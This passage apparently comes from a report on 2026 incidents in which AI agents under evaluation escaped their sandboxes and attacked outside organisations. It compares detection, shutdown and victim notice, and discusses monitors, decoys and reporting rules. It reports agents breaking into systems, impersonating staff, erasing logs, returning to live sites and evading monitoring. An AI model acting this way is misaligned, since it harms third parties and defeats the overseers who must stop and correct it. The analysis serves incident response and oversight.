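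## Detecting, stopping and reporting: the cases compared

Isolation can fail even when testers plan it well. The damage then depends on how soon someone notices, who can stop the agents, and when the people affected find out. The table compares five incidents from 2026. The dates of discovery and notice in the Medicare case come from UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Those for the false murder tip come from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

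| Incident | First outside action | First alert | Recognition | Shutdown | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | 8 July | 27 June, about the mirror; 19 July, the alert that led to discovery | 20 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Attack on an open-source project and related actions (UK AISI) | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 28 July | Before disclosure | August |
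| Three break-ins from Irregular's test ranges (Anthropic) | April | None | 24 July | 23 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | None reported | August | None reported | Mid-September | September |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | None reported | Late September | None reported | Early October | 9 October |

UK AISI reacted fastest. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had ended every run within an hour. But the agents had already been acting against outsiders for three days, and the alert was partly luck. According to UK AISI, the agent triggered it by using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, the institute might have noticed later.

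At OpenAI, by contrast, alerts came early but staff didn't act on what they showed. Staff knew about the message board by 27 June, 11 days before agents got out through the rebuilt mirror, but let the evaluation continue. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, since the existing one had already led staff to the message board.

The response on 19 July was also slow. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and the shutdown began at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read the 956 stored secrets and took over a machine that ran the mirror. Stopping the runs within an hour, as UK AISI did, would probably have prevented both. OpenAI had a harder job, though, since UK AISI had only 122 runs to stop.

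Anthropic had no alert. Its earliest July disclosure concerned a break-in about three months old, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Once its staff began looking, though, they stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day, before they had confirmed any incident.

### What each kind of monitoring can detect

Network monitoring looks for unusual traffic, such as UK AISI's Tor connection or the port sweep at OpenAI. It works during a run and doesn't depend on anything the model writes, so an agent can't evade it with a misleading explanation. But it works poorly in hacking tests, where attack traffic is normal, and for harms such as the false police tip.

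Reviewing transcripts afterwards can reveal harm even when the traffic looked ordinary. Testers can also search them again when they learn of a new problem, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement. But by then the harm has already happened, and a search can miss things, as Anthropic's first one did.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works during the run, so it may catch a plan before the agent carries it out. It would have had plenty of evidence to flag in July, when many of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. It is less reliable when a model convinces itself to attack, as Mythos 5 did.

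Testers can also plant decoys, such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises federal guidance from October 2026 that recommends placing decoys where only an escaped agent would find them. A decoy should raise very few false alarms, but it detects only agents that touch it. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems.

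The same guidance advises testers to keep agents from accessing the monitors and their logs, and to assume that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it. The concern is realistic because METR and Redwood found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

### Six break-ins and 1,410 false alarms

Serious incidents are rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose Anthropic had monitored the 141,006 runs it searched in July, six of which involved a break-in. The monitor catches all six but wrongly flags 1% of the others:

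(141,006 − 6) × 1% = 1,410 false alarms.

Staff would then have 1,416 flagged runs, of which

6 ÷ 1,416 ≈ 0.4%

were real. They would have to dismiss about 235 false alarms for each break-in. At half an hour per flag, that comes to 708 hours of work. Some of these false alarms might still be useful, for instance by revealing that an agent had cheated, but reviewers who are nearly always wrong to worry will tend to stop worrying.

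Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would leave only 14 false alarms, and 30% of the flags would be real. If a monitor can't achieve that, staff can combine its flags with a second signal. Suppose a network monitor also flags all six break-ins, but only 2% of the 1,410 false alarms. The two monitors would then agree on six break-ins and about 28 false alarms, so roughly 18% of the shared flags would be real.

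This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two monitors that read the same reasoning may both be misled by the same excuse, so it is better to pair one that reads text with one that watches traffic. If an alert requires both signals, staff never hear about any of the six break-ins that the network monitor misses. It would be safer to call staff immediately when both monitors flag a run and send runs flagged by only one to a slower review.

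Severity levels also help staff decide what to look at first. Staff can wait until morning to review an agent that looked up an answer on a public website, but not one that has gained administrator access. OpenAI is writing rules that set a response for each level. Its list of behaviours that may require escalation includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the activity that responders traced on 27 June involved both.

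A large developer may have far more to sort. The first scan in Anthropic's later search flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, still millions more than people could read, so Anthropic had to rely on a Claude model for the next step. That model's mistakes affected what staff saw.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rules

OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. When the monitor detects something worrying, the goal is for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, go at any hour to on-call staff, who can end the experiment.

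Under a second rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The evaluation on 27 June continued because nobody thought it had to stop, whereas under the new rule staff would have needed a good reason to let it continue.

If each step took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after a production server first disclosed its settings. The new rules might not have stopped that. But agents didn't run their first command on a Hugging Face server until about 11 hours later, so a pause after an hour would still have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends evaluations automatically if on-call staff don't respond.

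The rule will be hard to follow if alerts are frequent. In a test about as large as July's, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents would produce 200 false alarms. Pausing for each one that staff couldn't explain in half an hour might bring testing to a halt, and staff under pressure to finish would be tempted to dismiss alerts too easily.

Nobody has independently tested OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI developed the expanded monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't include the number of harmless runs the monitor would have flagged. A fair test would include thousands of ordinary transcripts and some attacks the monitor's designers had never seen.

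### Authority to stop a run

Someone on duty must be able to end a test without first proving that harm has occurred. Stopping by mistake wastes computing time and delays results, but continuing by mistake can compromise an outside company's data. OpenAI is now specifying who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The people running an evaluation should not make the final decision alone, because they want the results.

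The person in charge also needs a deputy. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that didn't exist. They also impersonated its staff and tried to attack its database. Trajectory later acknowledged that a gap in oversight had opened when a manager went on medical leave.

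Trajectory tried to contain the agents by redirecting them to a local copy of the site. They recognised the copy and twice went back to the real site. Ending the runs would have been safer.

A developer that tries to shut down its agents may miss some of them. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Six days later, it found and shut down another, little-used version. A developer therefore needs an up-to-date list of which models are running and where. In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company by type of task or agent.

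Testers should also stop the test if they can no longer see what an agent is doing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the federal guidance calls for shutdown policies to cover cases where a monitor fails or shows signs of tampering. Otherwise an agent could gain unsupervised time by crashing its monitor.

### Keeping the evidence

Shutting down a machine can destroy evidence that exists only in working memory. Responders should therefore disconnect the machine from the network first where they can, then copy its state. Saved files can also be decisive. Files from the agents' outside storage account led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

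The federal guidance lists what to keep, to the extent that an investigation needs it: the model's weights, versions saved during training, the test environment, network logs, and records of actions that a safeguard blocked, which show what the agent was trying to do. Logs should have timestamps and resist tampering, so a copy stored inside the sandbox isn't enough. During the July tests, some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their message logs.

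The guidance also recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family check the analysis. The METR and Redwood review, which came before the guidance, relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating part of that work with another developer's model would show how much the choice of model affected the results.

Keeping more evidence can conflict with privacy rules, since transcripts may contain personal data that the developer should delete. National Law Review advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. One reasonable approach is to delete transcripts on a normal schedule but keep the relevant ones if someone reports a problem. But a six-month limit would have deleted the transcripts of Anthropic's January run, so the retention period shouldn't be too short.

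### Notice to those affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realised its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its three July incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations on the Monday, though it initially reached only two of the three. In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the incident in August but didn't tell the Australian government until mid-September, weeks in which Services Australia could have been checking its server.

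Hoefer points out that the Philadelphia case involves at least three clocks. The effect of a deadline depends heavily on which clock it uses. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have helped Services Australia considerably. It would have helped the Philadelphia police much less, because most of their wait passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part.

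Victims often can't discover an attack on their own. Neither of the organisations Anthropic reached in July had detected the break-in, and Australia's systems didn't detect the attack on the Medicare portal. Developers and evaluators should therefore notify victims even if the apparent damage is small. A company that knows about a break-in can replace its passwords and look for damage that the developer's transcripts don't show.

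The people to notify include those whose accounts or systems an agent used on its way to another system. In the Hugging Face incident, these included Modal's customer and the owner of the storage account. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to contact the users the agents had dealt with. The federal guidance recommends notifying such third parties and giving the timeline and transcripts to affected organisations' responders.

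Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, still considers victims "dangerously exposed" under this guidance. The criticism is fair in that the guidance is voluntary and victims can't insist that anyone follow it, but the guidance does cover notice and the sharing of evidence.

### Contracts that let customers re-examine old tests

When an evaluator discovers that the environment used in one customer's test was faulty, its other customers need to know whether their tests used it too. A commentary in SC Media argues that most contracts require the evaluator to report only problems in the customer's own test, and it recommends three additions to those contracts.

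The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network rules, the list of targets, and the model's safeguards. It would have to notify customers of any serious fault in an environment their runs had used, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. Customers could also ask it to check their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

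Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved too. A smaller customer without a close relationship to the evaluator might have to rely on its contract to be told that quickly.

The record must show what the network actually allowed. At Irregular, a record of the intended settings might have listed no internet access, and a later search for open connections would have missed every affected run. An automatic connection test at the start of each run, with the result saved with the transcript, would avoid this. The evaluator would also have to keep the records long enough for the right to be useful.

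These clauses protect the evaluator's customers more than outsiders. Epoch AI proposed broader standards after the Trajectory test: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test, and full reporting afterwards. Consent would prevent many of the worst surprises, but an agent with open internet access could reach almost anyone, and testers can't get consent from organisations they don't expect the agent to contact.

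### Reporting duties and standards by December 2026

Some reporting laws existed when the incidents occurred, but they had gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

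GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. The argument for including near misses is strong, because a report on the message board in June, before any agent had entered Hugging Face's systems, could have led someone outside OpenAI to ask why the evaluation was still running.

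In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it appointed an official to design the reporting process. A task force's demand is not a legal duty. Federal guidance followed on 16 October, when the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It asks developers to share incidents and near misses with the government after meeting any legal duties to report.

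The document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event counts even if it affects no outsiders, so the June break-in to OpenAI's own mirror would qualify. If an agent follows hidden instructions planted by an attacker, the attack is the main cause, so the event isn't primarily a control incident.

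Anthropic's cases at Irregular are harder to classify. The prompts set no explicit limits on where the models could look, but the definition includes implicit limits, and the document lists exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example. Both points suggest that these cases would count. A reporting rule should explicitly cover such cases, because a developer deciding whether to report its own incident has an incentive to read the definition narrowly.

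Shared standards were still unfinished at the end of the year. The guidance lists severity scores as future work, so two developers could follow it and rate the same event differently. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) also lists an update to the agency's general incident response guide as future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, that update may include a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. These plans deal directly with the gap the 2026 incidents exposed.

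Australia has gone further in principle. In November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare incident, and the prime minister said it would set up an AI safety regulator. But the review recommended only that the government consider a mandatory reporting duty with time limits, so accepting the recommendation did not create one.

Companies also have legal reasons to say less. Hoefer warns that while other developers can learn what failed from a candid report, a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use it to learn what the company knew and when. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena the same week the company published its technical report. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Those are allegations,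 but they give any company's lawyers reason to advise caution.

GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which offer some legal protection in return for early and honest reports. Protection should cover the contents of an early report but not the conduct it describes. Otherwise, a developer could run a reckless test and avoid the consequences by reporting it quickly.

Neely is more optimistic about voluntary disclosure. He compares the Trajectory and Epoch reports to the private ship inspections that came before government regulation, and argues that each organisation was honest because it knew the other would publish. That pressure exists only when the other organisation has noticed the incident. Trajectory could expect Epoch to publish its own account, but two of the organisations that Claude broke into had nothing to publish until Anthropic told them about the break-ins.
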